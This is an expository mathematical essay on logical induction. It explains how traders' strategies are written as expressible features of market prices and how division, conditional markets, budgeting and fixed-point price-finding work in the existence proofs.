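# Expressible features: the language of trading strategies in logical induction

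## Traders, prices and the definition of an expressible feature

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Logical Induction*. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market and require that no efficient betting program can make unlimited money at limited risk. Each program's strategy must be written in a small formal language whose expressions are called expressible features. These are functions of the market's prices, built from a few arithmetical operations, that determine how many shares the program buys or sells.

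Logical induction was developed because ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, since any statement implies a true one. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. So a reasoner who obeys those laws has to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2 before doing any calculation, whereas most people would say 10 per cent and consider that reasonable.

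The classical argument for the laws of probability, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for a reasoner who cannot know every logical truth. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks to set up such bets. Logical induction keeps the idea of betting but weakens the standard, so that the reasoner may lose some money, but not an unlimited amount, to a bookmaker with a fast program.

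### Sentences as shares

A share in a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. A *market* is a computable sequence of daily price lists, each of which gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1. The prices need not be sensible, so a market may price "1+1=2" at 50 cents for ever.

The theory uses worlds to value shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence, possibly inconsistently. A *deductive process* runs alongside the market. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences in which each set contains the one before. The set for day n can be thought of as the theorems proved so far. The standard example in *Logical Induction* is every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof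 of at most n characters. A world is *plausible* on day n if it respects the logical connectives and makes every sentence in that day's set true.

To respect the connectives, a world only has to make "φ and ψ" true if it makes φ true and ψ true, and follow the corresponding rules for "or" and "not". Propositional logic treats "1+1=2" as an atom with no inner structure, so on the first day there can be plausible worlds in which it is false. Those worlds remain plausible until the deductive process produces something that excludes them. The theory therefore separates what a reasoner knows on a given day from what would follow after more work.

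### Exploitation and the logical induction criterion

A trader buys and sells shares each day at that day's prices, and it may sell shares it does not own. Its net worth in a given world is its cash plus one dollar for each share it holds in a sentence true in that world, minus one dollar for each share it has sold short in such a sentence. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

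Suppose that a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and that a trader buys one share daily. Until the proof arrives, the trader has lost 50 cents per day in the worst plausible world. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader's largest plausible loss is $49.50. From then on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader has gained 50 cents on every share it has bought. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its plausible losses never exceed $49.50.

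A trader can also profit from sentences that no proof will ever settle. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in total. Once the deductive process has produced "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in all of them. This gain counts even though neither sentence ever pays out.

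A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) summarizes the criterion as the requirement that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Polynomial time is partly a convenient choice. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a tighter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and in their shorter 2017 paper they describe polynomial time as "not crucial" to the definition.

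The main theorem of "Logical Induction" is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Many other theorems describe how such a market behaves, and many of their proofs follow one pattern. Suppose that the price of φ kept dropping below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time. That trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor the price has to converge. The details of the language for writing traders matter because if the language cannot express the trader used in a proof, the proof fails and the theorem may fail too.

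### A function of prices in place of an order

On day n the trader's program receives only the number n, not the prices. It outputs a function that turns any possible history of prices, up to and including day n, into an order such as "buy three shares of φ". There is no order until the day's prices have gone into the function.

This order lets the algorithm that constructs a logical inductor choose the day's prices after seeing the function, so that the function gains almost nothing at those prices. It also means that the polynomial time limit applies to *writing* the function. A market is computable, so a program could in principle compute past prices itself, but the definition doesn't limit how long that takes. In general, then, a trader can respond to prices only in ways that its function can express.

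The function must be continuous, so a small change in prices may change the order only a little. Let χ be a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents"; arithmetic can express such sentences by Gödel's technique of self-reference. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ at any price below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. At 30 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 70 cents. At 50 cents, χ is false and the trader gains 50 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price. Suppose it repeats this strategy with a new sentence of this kind for each day, placing a new bet only when the deductive process has settled the last one. It never risks more than 50 cents and its winnings grow without limit, so it exploits every market. If the rules allowed this trader, there would be no logical inductors. A continuous strategy cannot do the same, because if it buys χ at one price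 and sells it at another, then at some price in between it does neither. A trader might buy a full share up to 49 cents, sell a full share from 51 cents upwards, and change its order linearly between those prices, so that it does not trade at exactly 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can see prices, and they prove that a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences converge to 50 cents.

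Levine's one-sentence summary leaves out this condition, which is reasonable in a survey, but if traders could respond to prices in any way they liked, no market would satisfy the summary as written. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch several proofs with discontinuous traders, such as one that buys below 40 cents and sells above 60, and they warn that it "is not a well-formed trader". The full proofs replace such traders with continuous ones that approximate them closely enough.

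### From valuation features to expressible features

A *valuation* is any assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to the sentences. A day's prices and a world are both valuations. A *valuation feature* is a continuous function that takes an infinite sequence of valuations, one for each day, and returns a real number. Its value depends only on the valuations up to some day n, called the *rank* of the feature. A strategy for day 7 may use features of rank 7 or less, so it can react only to prices from day 7 and earlier.

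The simplest valuation feature looks up a single price. For a sentence φ and a day n, the *price feature* pₙ(φ) returns the price of φ on day n. (The authors write it as φ with a star and the day as a superscript.)

A program cannot write every valuation feature, because there is a constant feature for each real number and there are more real numbers than finite texts. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a smaller class of features that can be written down. An *expressible feature* is a valuation feature that can be built from price features and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and *safe reciprocation*, which takes x to 1/max(1, x).

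"Logical Induction" gives max(0, p₆(φ) − p₇(ψ)) as an example of an expressible feature. It returns the difference between the price of φ on day 6 and the price of ψ on day 7 if φ's price was higher, and 0 otherwise. If those prices are 50 and 20 cents, the value is 0.3. The feature's rank is 7, the later of the two days.

Safe reciprocation replaces any divisor below 1 with 1, so its result always lies between 0 and 1. The ordinary reciprocal 1/x is undefined at x = 0 and grows without limit as x approaches 0 from above, which is a problem because a price can be 0. With the safe version, all four operations are continuous, as is any combination of them. Nobody therefore has to check a strategy for jumps. The operations also turn rational numbers into rational numbers. Since market prices are rational, a computer can calculate an expressible feature's value exactly, using fractions.

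A trader needs more than these four operations in daily use, but the rest follow from them.

| Operation | How to write it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, x − y | x + (−1)·y | 0.7 + (−1)·0.4 = 0.3 |
| Minimum, min(x, y) | −max(−x, −y) | −max(−0.7, −0.4) = 0.4 |
| Absolute value, \|x\| | max(x, −x) | max(−0.3, 0.3) = 0.3 |
| Clipping to [0, 1] | max(0, min(1, x)) | 1.3 becomes 1; −0.2 becomes 0 |
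| Reciprocal with floor d, 1/max(d, x) | (1/d) · 1/max(1, x/d) | with d = 0.01 and x = 0.2: 100 · 1/20 = 5 |

The last row deserves a derivation, since the primitive operation seems to be of little use for prices. Prices never exceed 1, so safe reciprocation applied directly to a price returns 1 every time. The remedy is to enlarge the price first. Let d be any rational number above 0. Dividing x by d is multiplication by the rational constant 1/d, which the language has. Then

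max(1, x/d) = max(d, x)/d,

because multiplying both sides by d gives max(d, x) in each case. Safe reciprocation of x/d therefore returns d/max(d, x), and a further multiplication by 1/d leaves 1/max(d, x). So the floor of 1 in the primitive operation is only a choice of unit, and a trader may set its own floor as low as it likes, provided that it stays above 0. If a trader knows that some quantity never falls below d, the floor never comes into play and the trader has true division by that quantity.

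Clipping also repairs the trader that bet on χ. The expression

max(−1, min(1, 100·(1/2 − pₙ(χ))))

equals 1 at any price up to 49 cents, −1 from 51 cents upwards, and 0 at exactly 50 cents. It is the sliding strategy described above, in a form that a program can write down. A steeper slide only needs a larger constant than 100, although no constant gives the jump itself.

### Trading strategies and the cash term

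An expressible feature supplies a quantity. A *trading strategy* for day n attaches such quantities to sentences and keeps account of the money. It has the form

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξₖφₖ,

where φ₁ to φₖ are sentences, ξ₁ to ξₖ are expressible features of rank at most n, and each ξᵢ is the number of shares of φᵢ to buy, a negative number being a sale. The *cash term* c records what the purchases cost and the sales bring in at the day's prices:

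c = −(ξ₁·pₙ(φ₁) + … + ξₖ·pₙ(φₖ)).

The trader does not choose c, because the share quantities and prices determine it. For example, if φ is priced at 40 cents and ψ at 30 cents, buying three shares of φ costs $1.20 and selling two shares of ψ brings in 60 cents, so c is −0.6 and the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ.

Putting the cash next to the shares it pays for gives the same strategy in another form:

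T = ξ₁·(φ₁ − pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket stands for one share bought at the going price. If we value the trade at market prices by replacing each sentence with its price, every bracket becomes zero, and so does the sum, whatever the features ξᵢ are. A trade gains or loses only when we value it by a world instead of the day's prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a trader who knows some arithmetic and doubts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). The market prices are 90 cents for "1+1=2", 5 cents for "1+1≠2" and 98 cents for the conjecture. The trader buys four shares of "1+1=2", sells three of "1+1≠2" and sells one of the conjecture, for a net outlay of $2.47. In a world where 1+1=2, the four shares bought are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three shares of "1+1≠2". If Goldbach's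 conjecture is false in that world, the trader gains $1.53. If it is true, the trader owes $1 on the conjecture share and gains 53 cents.

### Trading a sentence against its double negation

The same paper has a strategy for day 5 in which the quantities really do depend on prices. It trades φ against ¬¬φ, the sentence "it is not the case that not φ". The two have the same truth value in every plausible world, but they are different strings of symbols, and a market may price them differently. Write a for p₅(φ) and b for p₅(¬¬φ). The strategy is

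T = (b − a)·(φ − a) + (a − b)·(¬¬φ − b).

Let φ cost 30 cents and ¬¬φ cost 50 cents. The first quantity is 0.2, so the trader buys a fifth of a share of φ for 6 cents. The second is −0.2, so it sells a fifth of a share of ¬¬φ and receives 10 cents. The trade comes to

T = 0.04 + 0.2φ − 0.2(¬¬φ).

Valued at market prices, the φ shares are worth 6 cents, the ¬¬φ shares count for minus 10 cents, and the cash is 4 cents. These add up to zero, as they must. In a plausible world both sentences are true or both are false, so the two holdings cancel and the 4 cents remain. The algebra is the same for all prices. Let w be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The trade is then worth

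(b − a)·(w − a) + (a − b)·(w − b) = (b − a)²,

where w has dropped out.

The expression contains no test for which sentence is cheaper. If the two prices are swapped, both quantities change sign, and the trader buys ¬¬φ and sells φ for the same gain of 4 cents. As the prices approach each other, the order shrinks smoothly to zero, so the strategy stays continuous where buying turns into selling.

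A trader can repeat this every day at the new prices. After n days its net worth in every plausible world is the sum of the squared gaps so far, which is never negative. If that sum had no upper bound, the trader would exploit the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor. The sum is therefore finite, and the gap between the two prices tends to 0. A lasting gap of one cent, for example, would earn the trader a hundredth of a cent every day, so its net worth would grow without bound.

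### "Somewhat arbitrary"

This trader did not use maximum or safe reciprocation, two of the operations the language allows. In a footnote, Garrabrant and colleagues write that expressible features generalise arithmetic circuits (networks of additions and multiplications) and that the specific definition is "somewhat arbitrary". They consider it important that the features are continuous, that a program can specify them compactly in polynomial time, and that they are expressive enough to pick out a variety of inefficiencies in a market. Their 2017 paper does not list operations. It defines a strategy as a continuous function "expressed in some computable language", without naming the language.

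Each of the three requirements can be tested against particular traders and languages. If continuity is the property that the existence of prices depends on, then a quite different language of continuous functions should also have logical inductors. The compactness requirement implies that notation could matter by itself, because a program might finish writing a strategy in time in one notation but not in another that expresses the same functions. Expressive power is the vaguest requirement, since the footnote does not specify which inefficiencies a trader must be able to catch. One can make it precise by finding the trader used to prove each theorem and checking which operations that trader needs.

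## A trader that needs a ratio of two prices

The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues define the *conditional price* of φ given ψ in the same way, with market prices in place of probabilities. If "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents and ψ costs 50 cents, the conditional price of φ given ψ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

Replacing every price in a logical inductor for some theory with the conditional price given ψ produces the *conditional market*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this market is a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. They also allow the condition to grow, so that day n's prices are conditional on the first n sentences of an efficiently computable list. One can therefore start with a logical inductor that assumes no axioms, condition it on Peano arithmetic, and get a logical inductor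 for arithmetic. The post *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* relies on this when it proposes a single "universal inductor" that yields a logical inductor for a theory by conditioning.

The proof needs a trader that divides one price by another, and the language of expressible features has no ordinary division.

### Why the plain ratio is not a feature

Let x be the price of "φ and ψ" on a given day and y the price of ψ. Market prices may take a while to reflect how "and" works, so x can be greater than y. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market where, on day 17, "φ and ψ" is priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability x/y equal to 1,200 per cent. They therefore cap the conditional price at 1. They also set it to 1 when y is 0, a choice they call nonstandard but convenient.

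The cap removes part of the difficulty with small denominators. If x stays at 10 cents while y falls towards 0, the capped ratio reaches 1 when y reaches 10 cents and stays there. But if both prices fall towards 0, the ratio stays at 0.4 when x is always 40 per cent of y, and at 0.9 when x is always 90 per cent of y. Both ratios occur at prices arbitrarily close to zero, so no value at x = y = 0 can make the function continuous there. The conditional price is therefore not a valuation feature, and no language of continuous functions can contain it.

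The safe version is

x / max(d, y),

where d is a rational number above 0. This is x times the reciprocal with floor d, so it is an expressible feature, and it equals x/y whenever y is at least d. Below the floor it is too low. With d at 0.01, prices of 0.002 and 0.005 give 0.2, although the true ratio is 0.4.

### A bet that counts only if ψ is true

A conditional price is useful to a trader because it is the fair price of a conditional bet. At the prices above, the trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 20 cents and sells 0.4 shares of ψ for the same amount. The trade costs nothing overall, and its value depends on which of φ and ψ are true.

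| World | Share of "φ and ψ" | 0.4 shares of ψ sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | +$1.00 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| ψ true, φ false | $0 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| ψ false | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the worlds where ψ is true, this is what the trader would get from buying one share of φ at 40 cents. If ψ is false, the trader neither gains nor loses.

The bet costs nothing because x − (x/y)·y = 0. If the trader uses the safe ratio and ψ costs less than d, the purchase and the sale no longer cancel. Suppose d is 0.01, "φ and ψ" costs 0.002, and ψ costs 0.005. The trader pays 0.002 for a share of "φ and ψ" and receives only 0.001 for selling 0.2 shares of ψ, so it loses 0.001 if ψ is false. A trader that repeats this every day has no limit on its losses, so it doesn't exploit the market. The proof therefore has to show that the price of ψ stays above some positive floor.

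### The lower bound on the price of ψ

Garrabrant and colleagues call the theorem that gives the lower bound on the price of ψ "non-dogmatism". If the theory doesn't refute ψ, a logical inductor's price for ψ converges to a number above 0.

To see why, suppose that the price converged to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would spend at most a dollar in total. Since the theory doesn't refute ψ, on every day there is a plausible world in which ψ is true, and in that world each share is worth a dollar. The number of shares grows without limit, so the trader would exploit the market. (The full proof makes this continuous by buying each share gradually, as the price falls from one level to half that level.)

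So the price of ψ has a positive limit, and if d is any rational number below that limit, the price is above d on all but finitely many days. We may have to choose a very small d, since a related theorem guarantees only that the limit is at least C·2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that prints ψ and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. But nobody has to calculate d, because the proof only needs a program with a suitable constant to exist.

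When the condition grows with n, it is not enough that each conjunction of the first n sentences has a positive limiting price, because those limits might shrink towards 0 as n increases. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out using a family of traders. Trader k buys at most k + 1 shares in total, and only at prices below 1/(k + 1), so it risks at most a dollar. If the limits had no common positive lower bound, every trader would complete its purchases, and since the sentences are jointly consistent with the theory, trader k would have a plausible profit of at least k dollars. A single trader could then run many of these traders on smaller and smaller scales, with a total risk of a dollar and no limit on its plausible profit. So a common bound exists. Another theorem, on how early a logical inductor's prices approach their later values, extends the bound to the price of the nth conjunction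 on day n.

The price of ψ is still too low on finitely many days. Those days matter even much later, because a strategy for day 1000 may refer to a conditional price from day 3. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore change the market by setting the price of ψ to 1 on each of those days. By another of their theorems, a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. In the altered market the price of ψ is always above d, so the safe ratio always equals the true ratio.

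A trader could also leave the market unaltered, not trade on those days, and store the price of ψ on each of them as a constant. If the price of ψ was q on day 3, the conditional price of a sentence χ on that day is min(1, (1/q)·p₃(χ and ψ)), or 1 if q is 0. This works only for a finite list of days. On all other days, the trader has to divide by a price that isn't available when it writes the strategy.

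If the theory refutes ψ, there is no floor, but the result holds trivially. Once the deductive process for the enlarged theory produces the contradiction, no world is plausible. A trader's plausible net worth therefore takes only finitely many values, so it is bounded.

### From the conditional market to the original one

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by contradiction that the conditional market is a logical inductor. They suppose that a trader, Alice, exploits the conditional market, and construct a second trader, Bob, who exploits the original market. Since the original market is a logical inductor, Bob cannot exist, and neither can Alice.

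Bob has to work out how many shares Alice would trade. Her orders are expressible features of the *conditional* prices, but Bob's may refer only to the original ones. So he goes through her expressions and replaces every price feature pᵢ(χ) with

min(1, pᵢ(χ and ψ) / max(d, pᵢ(ψ))).

This is where a ratio enters another trader's features. (The printed proof has a maximum in place of the outer minimum, but the definition of a conditional price requires the minimum.) If Alice buys max(0, 0.5 − pₙ(φ)) shares of φ, for example, Bob's version of her order becomes

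max(0, 0.5 − min(1, pₙ(φ and ψ) / max(d, pₙ(ψ)))).

At prices of 20 and 50 cents, both expressions give 0.1. The substitution uses only the permitted operations, so the result is also an expressible feature. Each price symbol becomes a somewhat longer expression, but Bob can still write his strategy in polynomial time.

For every share of φ that Alice buys, Bob makes one conditional bet on φ given ψ, and for every share she sells, he makes the reverse bet. If "φ and ψ" costs no more than ψ, Bob's trade is worth the same as Alice's in every world where ψ is true and is worth nothing in every world where ψ is false.

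The cap on conditional prices causes trouble when "φ and ψ" costs more than ψ. At prices of 12 cents and 1 cent, respectively, Alice buys φ at the capped price of $1 and breaks even if φ is true. Bob's bet requires him to sell 12 shares of ψ, so he loses $11 if φ and ψ are both true. If he sells only one share of ψ instead, he pays 11 cents for the trade and loses it whenever ψ is false. Neither bet adequately copies Alice's trade.

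Bob therefore stops buying in this situation. He loses nothing, because Alice cannot profit from a share that costs her a dollar. He can't stop abruptly, since his orders must be continuous, so he multiplies his purchases by a *continuous threshold indicator*, a function that moves between 0 and 1 in a straight line over a short interval instead of jumping at a threshold. His indicator s is 1 while the uncapped ratio is at most 1 and falls to 0 as the ratio rises from 1 to 1 + e, for some small e. If Alice's order is a, Bob makes min(a, a·s) bets. For a purchase, a is positive and the minimum is a·s. For a sale, a is negative and the minimum is a itself, so Bob sells in full. This doesn't hurt him, because when the ratio is above 1 he sells at a better price than Alice does.

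Within the short interval Bob still buys at slightly more than a dollar, and each purchase can leave him up to e dollars behind Alice. The proof sets

e = 2^(−n) / max(1, M)

on day n, where M is the total number of shares that Alice trades that day. Bob then falls behind by at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and by at most one dollar over all days together. This divisor has the floor of 1 that the primitive operation supplies, which keeps the expression defined on days when Alice doesn't trade.

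In a world where ψ is true, Bob's net worth is at least Alice's minus one dollar. Her net worth is bounded below and unbounded above in these worlds, so his is too. In a world where ψ is false, all his bets are worth 0, so his net worth is 0. Bob therefore exploits the original market. When the condition grows from day to day, a world may satisfy it for a while and then violate it. In that world, Bob's bets from the day of the violation onward are worth 0, and he made his earlier bets while the world was still plausible by Alice's standards, so his losses are still bounded.

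### When the division can be avoided

Some uses of a conditional price need no division. To check whether the conditional price of φ is above 0.3, a trader can multiply both sides of x/y > 0.3 by y and compare x with 0.3·y. Suppose that ψ never costs less than 10 cents. Then

max(0, min(1, 100·(x − 0.3·y)))

is 0 if the conditional price is at most 0.3 and 1 if it is at least 0.4, because in the second case x − 0.3·y is at least 0.1·y and so at least 0.01. Between 0.3 and 0.4 its value can differ from that of an indicator applied to the ratio itself. At prices of 15.5 and 50 cents the ratio is 0.31, and an indicator that rises from 0 at 0.3 to 1 at 0.4 would return 0.1, whereas this expression returns 0.5. For a trader that only wants to buy when the conditional price is high enough, the difference is harmless. Bob's rule for when to stop buying is also a comparison, of the ratio with 1,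 and the same method would remove the division from it.

A trader can make even the conditional bet without division if it accepts a different stake. It buys y shares of "φ and ψ" and sells x shares of ψ, instead of buying one share and selling x/y. At prices of 20 and 50 cents, this is half the original bet, with payoffs of 30 cents, −20 cents and 0. The trade costs nothing at any prices and needs no floor on the price of ψ. But its size now varies with that price, which is a problem for Bob. If Alice buys a share one day and sells it later, her position closes. If ψ costs 50 cents on the first day and 40 cents on the second, Bob buys half a share and then sells 0.4, so he still holds a tenth of a share that Alice doesn't. Nothing in the argument limits how much such remainders might cost him over time.

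Substitution into Alice's features is harder still, because a number of shares is not an inequality with two sides to multiply. Suppose that Alice's order is the difference between φ's conditional prices on days 5 and 6. In the original prices, with subscripts for the days, this is

x₅/y₅ − x₆/y₆ = (x₅·y₆ − x₆·y₅) / (y₅·y₆).

Bob can tell from the numerator alone whether Alice buys or sells, but he has to divide to find out how much. Alice may be any efficiently computable trader, so her features can contain conditional prices squared, multiplied together or inside a maximum. Bob needs a method that works for all such features.

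No combination of addition, multiplication and maximum equals the ratio x/y. Any such combination consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, so it equals a single polynomial P(x, y) on some small region of prices. If P(x, y) equalled x/y there, then y·P(x, y) would equal x on that region, and therefore everywhere, because two polynomials that agree on a region agree everywhere. But at y = 0, y·P(x, y) is 0 even when x is not. An exact copy of Alice therefore requires some form of division, although polynomials can approximate 1/y as closely as one likes when y is between d and 1.

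## Keeping a trader within its budget, and finding the day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that logical inductors exist also uses division. The proof gives an algorithm that computes a logical inductor for any deductive process. Every day, the algorithm combines the strategies of many traders into one strategy, written in the language of expressible features. It then searches for prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing.

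The algorithm has three parts. A *budgeter* rewrites a trader's strategy so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed sum. A *trading firm* combines the budgeted strategies of all efficiently computable traders into a single strategy, their weighted sum. A *market maker* uses the firm's strategy to set the day's prices. If any efficiently computable trader exploited the resulting market, the firm would exploit it too, but the market maker's prices prevent this.

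The firm itself is not efficiently computable. The algorithm has no time limit, and since it set all the earlier prices, it can use them as known numbers.

### Scaling an order to the money that is left

The firm needs budgets because the market maker's prices limit only the traders' combined gains. Suppose one trader gains a dollar every day and another loses a dollar every day. Together they gain nothing, so the prices may still let the first trader exploit the market. If the second trader must stop after losing ten dollars, its losses can offset only ten dollars of the first trader's gains.

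Let b be the trader's budget in dollars. In a given world, the trader's *remaining wealth* is b plus its net worth from earlier trades. Its *possible loss* in that world is the amount by which today's order would lower its net worth there. The budgeter multiplies the whole order by

1 / max(1, possible loss / remaining wealth),

using the smallest value that this factor takes in any world plausible that day.

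For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $3 has bought two shares of ψ at 50 cents each. Its remaining wealth is $2 if ψ is false and $4 if ψ is true. Today the trader orders ten shares of φ at 50 cents each.

| World | Remaining wealth | Possible loss today | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ false, φ false | $2 | $5 | 1/2.5 = 0.4 |
| ψ true, φ false | $4 | $5 | 1/1.25 = 0.8 |
| ψ false, φ true | $2 | −$5 (a gain) | 1 |
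| ψ true, φ true | $4 | −$5 (a gain) | 1 |

The smallest factor is 0.4, so the trader buys four shares for $2. In the worst world it loses exactly what it had left.

If the deductive process has already produced ψ, only the two worlds where ψ is true remain plausible. The smallest factor is then 0.8, and the trader may buy eight shares. In this algorithm, theorems affect prices only through budgets, because the market maker's calculation includes all worlds, even implausible ones.

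The factor has to be an expressible feature because the budgeter writes the strategy before the market maker chooses today's prices. The remaining wealth depends only on past prices, so it is a known rational number, and dividing by it means multiplying by a constant. The possible loss depends on today's price of φ, which we call p. The trader loses 10p in worlds where φ is false, so with $2 left the factor is 1/max(1, 5p). The trader buys all ten shares at prices up to 20 cents, where the possible loss equals its remaining wealth. Above 20 cents it buys 10/(5p) = 2/p shares, which always cost $2. The language can express this factor because it includes safe reciprocation, which turns x into 1/max(1, x).

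There are infinitely many worlds, but only the truth values of the sentences the trader has traded matter here. That leaves finitely many cases, and the budgeter can use truth tables to check which are plausible. It can then write the smallest factor as a minimum over the plausible cases.

The budgeter also stops the budgeted trader from making any more trades if the original trader's net worth has fallen to −b or lower on some earlier day, in a world plausible on that day. This keeps the remaining wealth above 0, so the division is always defined. The rule is discontinuous, because a tiny difference in yesterday's prices can decide whether the trader trades today. That is allowed because yesterday's prices are already fixed, and the strategy only has to be continuous in today's prices.

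*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses the same budget factor for gamblers who bet against a forecaster that assigns probabilities to sequences of observations. A gambler's bet must depend continuously on the current forecast, but its dependence on earlier forecasts need only be measurable, a much weaker condition that allows jumps.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three properties of the budgeter:

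1. If the original trader's net worth has stayed above −b in every plausible world up to and including today, the budgeter leaves today's order unchanged.
2. The budgeted trader's net worth never falls below −b in a plausible world.
3. If a trader exploits the market, its budgeted version also does so for some whole number b.

### Adding up all the traders

The trading firm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, which it builds by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial f. For day n, it runs the program on the number n for at most f(n) steps. If the program outputs a valid strategy for day n within that limit, the firm uses it. Otherwise, that entry in the list makes no trade that day.

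The time limit ensures that each entry produces a strategy every day. Without it, the firm could wait forever on a program that never finishes, and no program can list exactly the computable traders that always finish. The limit doesn't have to be polynomial for this purpose. Any list of traders works if a program can generate it and every trader on it is certain to produce a strategy each day.

Trader k joins the firm on day k. Missing its earlier trades changes its net worth by only a bounded amount, so it doesn't affect whether the trader exploits the market. Since nobody knows which budget is large enough for a given trader, the firm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget from 1 dollar up. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), so it can lose at most b·2^(−k−b) dollars. These losses add up to at most 2 dollars over all traders and budgets. If one copy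 has unlimited gains, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them and loses at most 2 dollars on everything else, so the firm also exploits the market.

On day n only n traders are active, but each has infinitely many copies, one for each budget, and the language does not allow infinite sums. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by computing a number C larger than any loss these traders could have suffered so far. A budget above C never restricts a trader, so all copies with such budgets place the same order as the original trader. For the kth trader, the weights of these copies add up to 2^(−k−C), so the firm can replace them with one copy of that weight.

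To find C, the firm needs a bound on every feature that holds at all possible prices. It works this out from the parts of the expression:

- A price is at most 1, and a rational constant is bounded by its absolute value.
- The bound on a sum is the sum of the bounds, and the bound on a product is their product.
- The bound on a maximum is the larger of the two bounds.
- The result of safe reciprocation is at most 1.

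The bounds can be crude. The earlier strategy for χ, max(−1, min(1, 100·(1/2 − pₙ(χ)))), never buys or sells more than one share. These rules give 1/2 − pₙ(χ) a bound of 1.5. Multiplying by 100 raises the bound to 150, and taking the minimum and maximum doesn't reduce it, so the firm allows for 150 shares. A larger bound than necessary only makes the firm write out more copies.

### Finding the day's prices

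The market maker now has one strategy and must find prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing in any world. To prove that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a map from one list of prices to another. For each sentence in the strategy, the new price is the old price plus the number of shares the firm would buy at the old prices, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1. They admit that adding a price to a quantity is odd, but the map has the property they need.

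If there are k sentences, a list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. If the firm buys φ at that point, the price of φ must already be a dollar, because otherwise the map would raise it. Similarly, if the firm sells φ, the price must already be 0. The firm therefore cannot gain in any world.

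With the strategy for χ above, the firm buys a share at a price of 0, so the map sends 0 to 1. At a price of 1 it sells a share, so the map sends 1 to 0. The only price that the map doesn't change is 50 cents. Applying the map repeatedly from 0 would alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, so the theorem guarantees that a suitable price exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

This argument requires only that the strategy be continuous in today's prices. *Defensive forecasting* (2005) uses the same idea in a game between a forecaster and a sceptic. In each round, the sceptic announces any continuous function from forecasts to bets, the forecaster announces a probability, and then the outcome is revealed as 0 or 1. The paper proves that the forecaster can always keep the sceptic's capital from growing. With a single probability, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. Either the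 sceptic bets nothing at some probability, which the forecaster can announce, or the sceptic bets in the same direction at every probability, and the forecaster announces 1 against a buyer or 0 against a seller. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the theorem to forecasts with many dimensions.

Kosoy goes further and proves that for any countable family of gamblers, there is a forecaster from whom none of them can make an infinite profit without going into infinite debt. The gamblers' bets do not have to be written in any language. Since nobody has to write down the sum over budgets, Kosoy can leave it infinite. The proof uses the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, but it gives no procedure for computing the forecasts. So continuity is enough for suitable prices to exist, and a language's other features are needed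 only to compute them.

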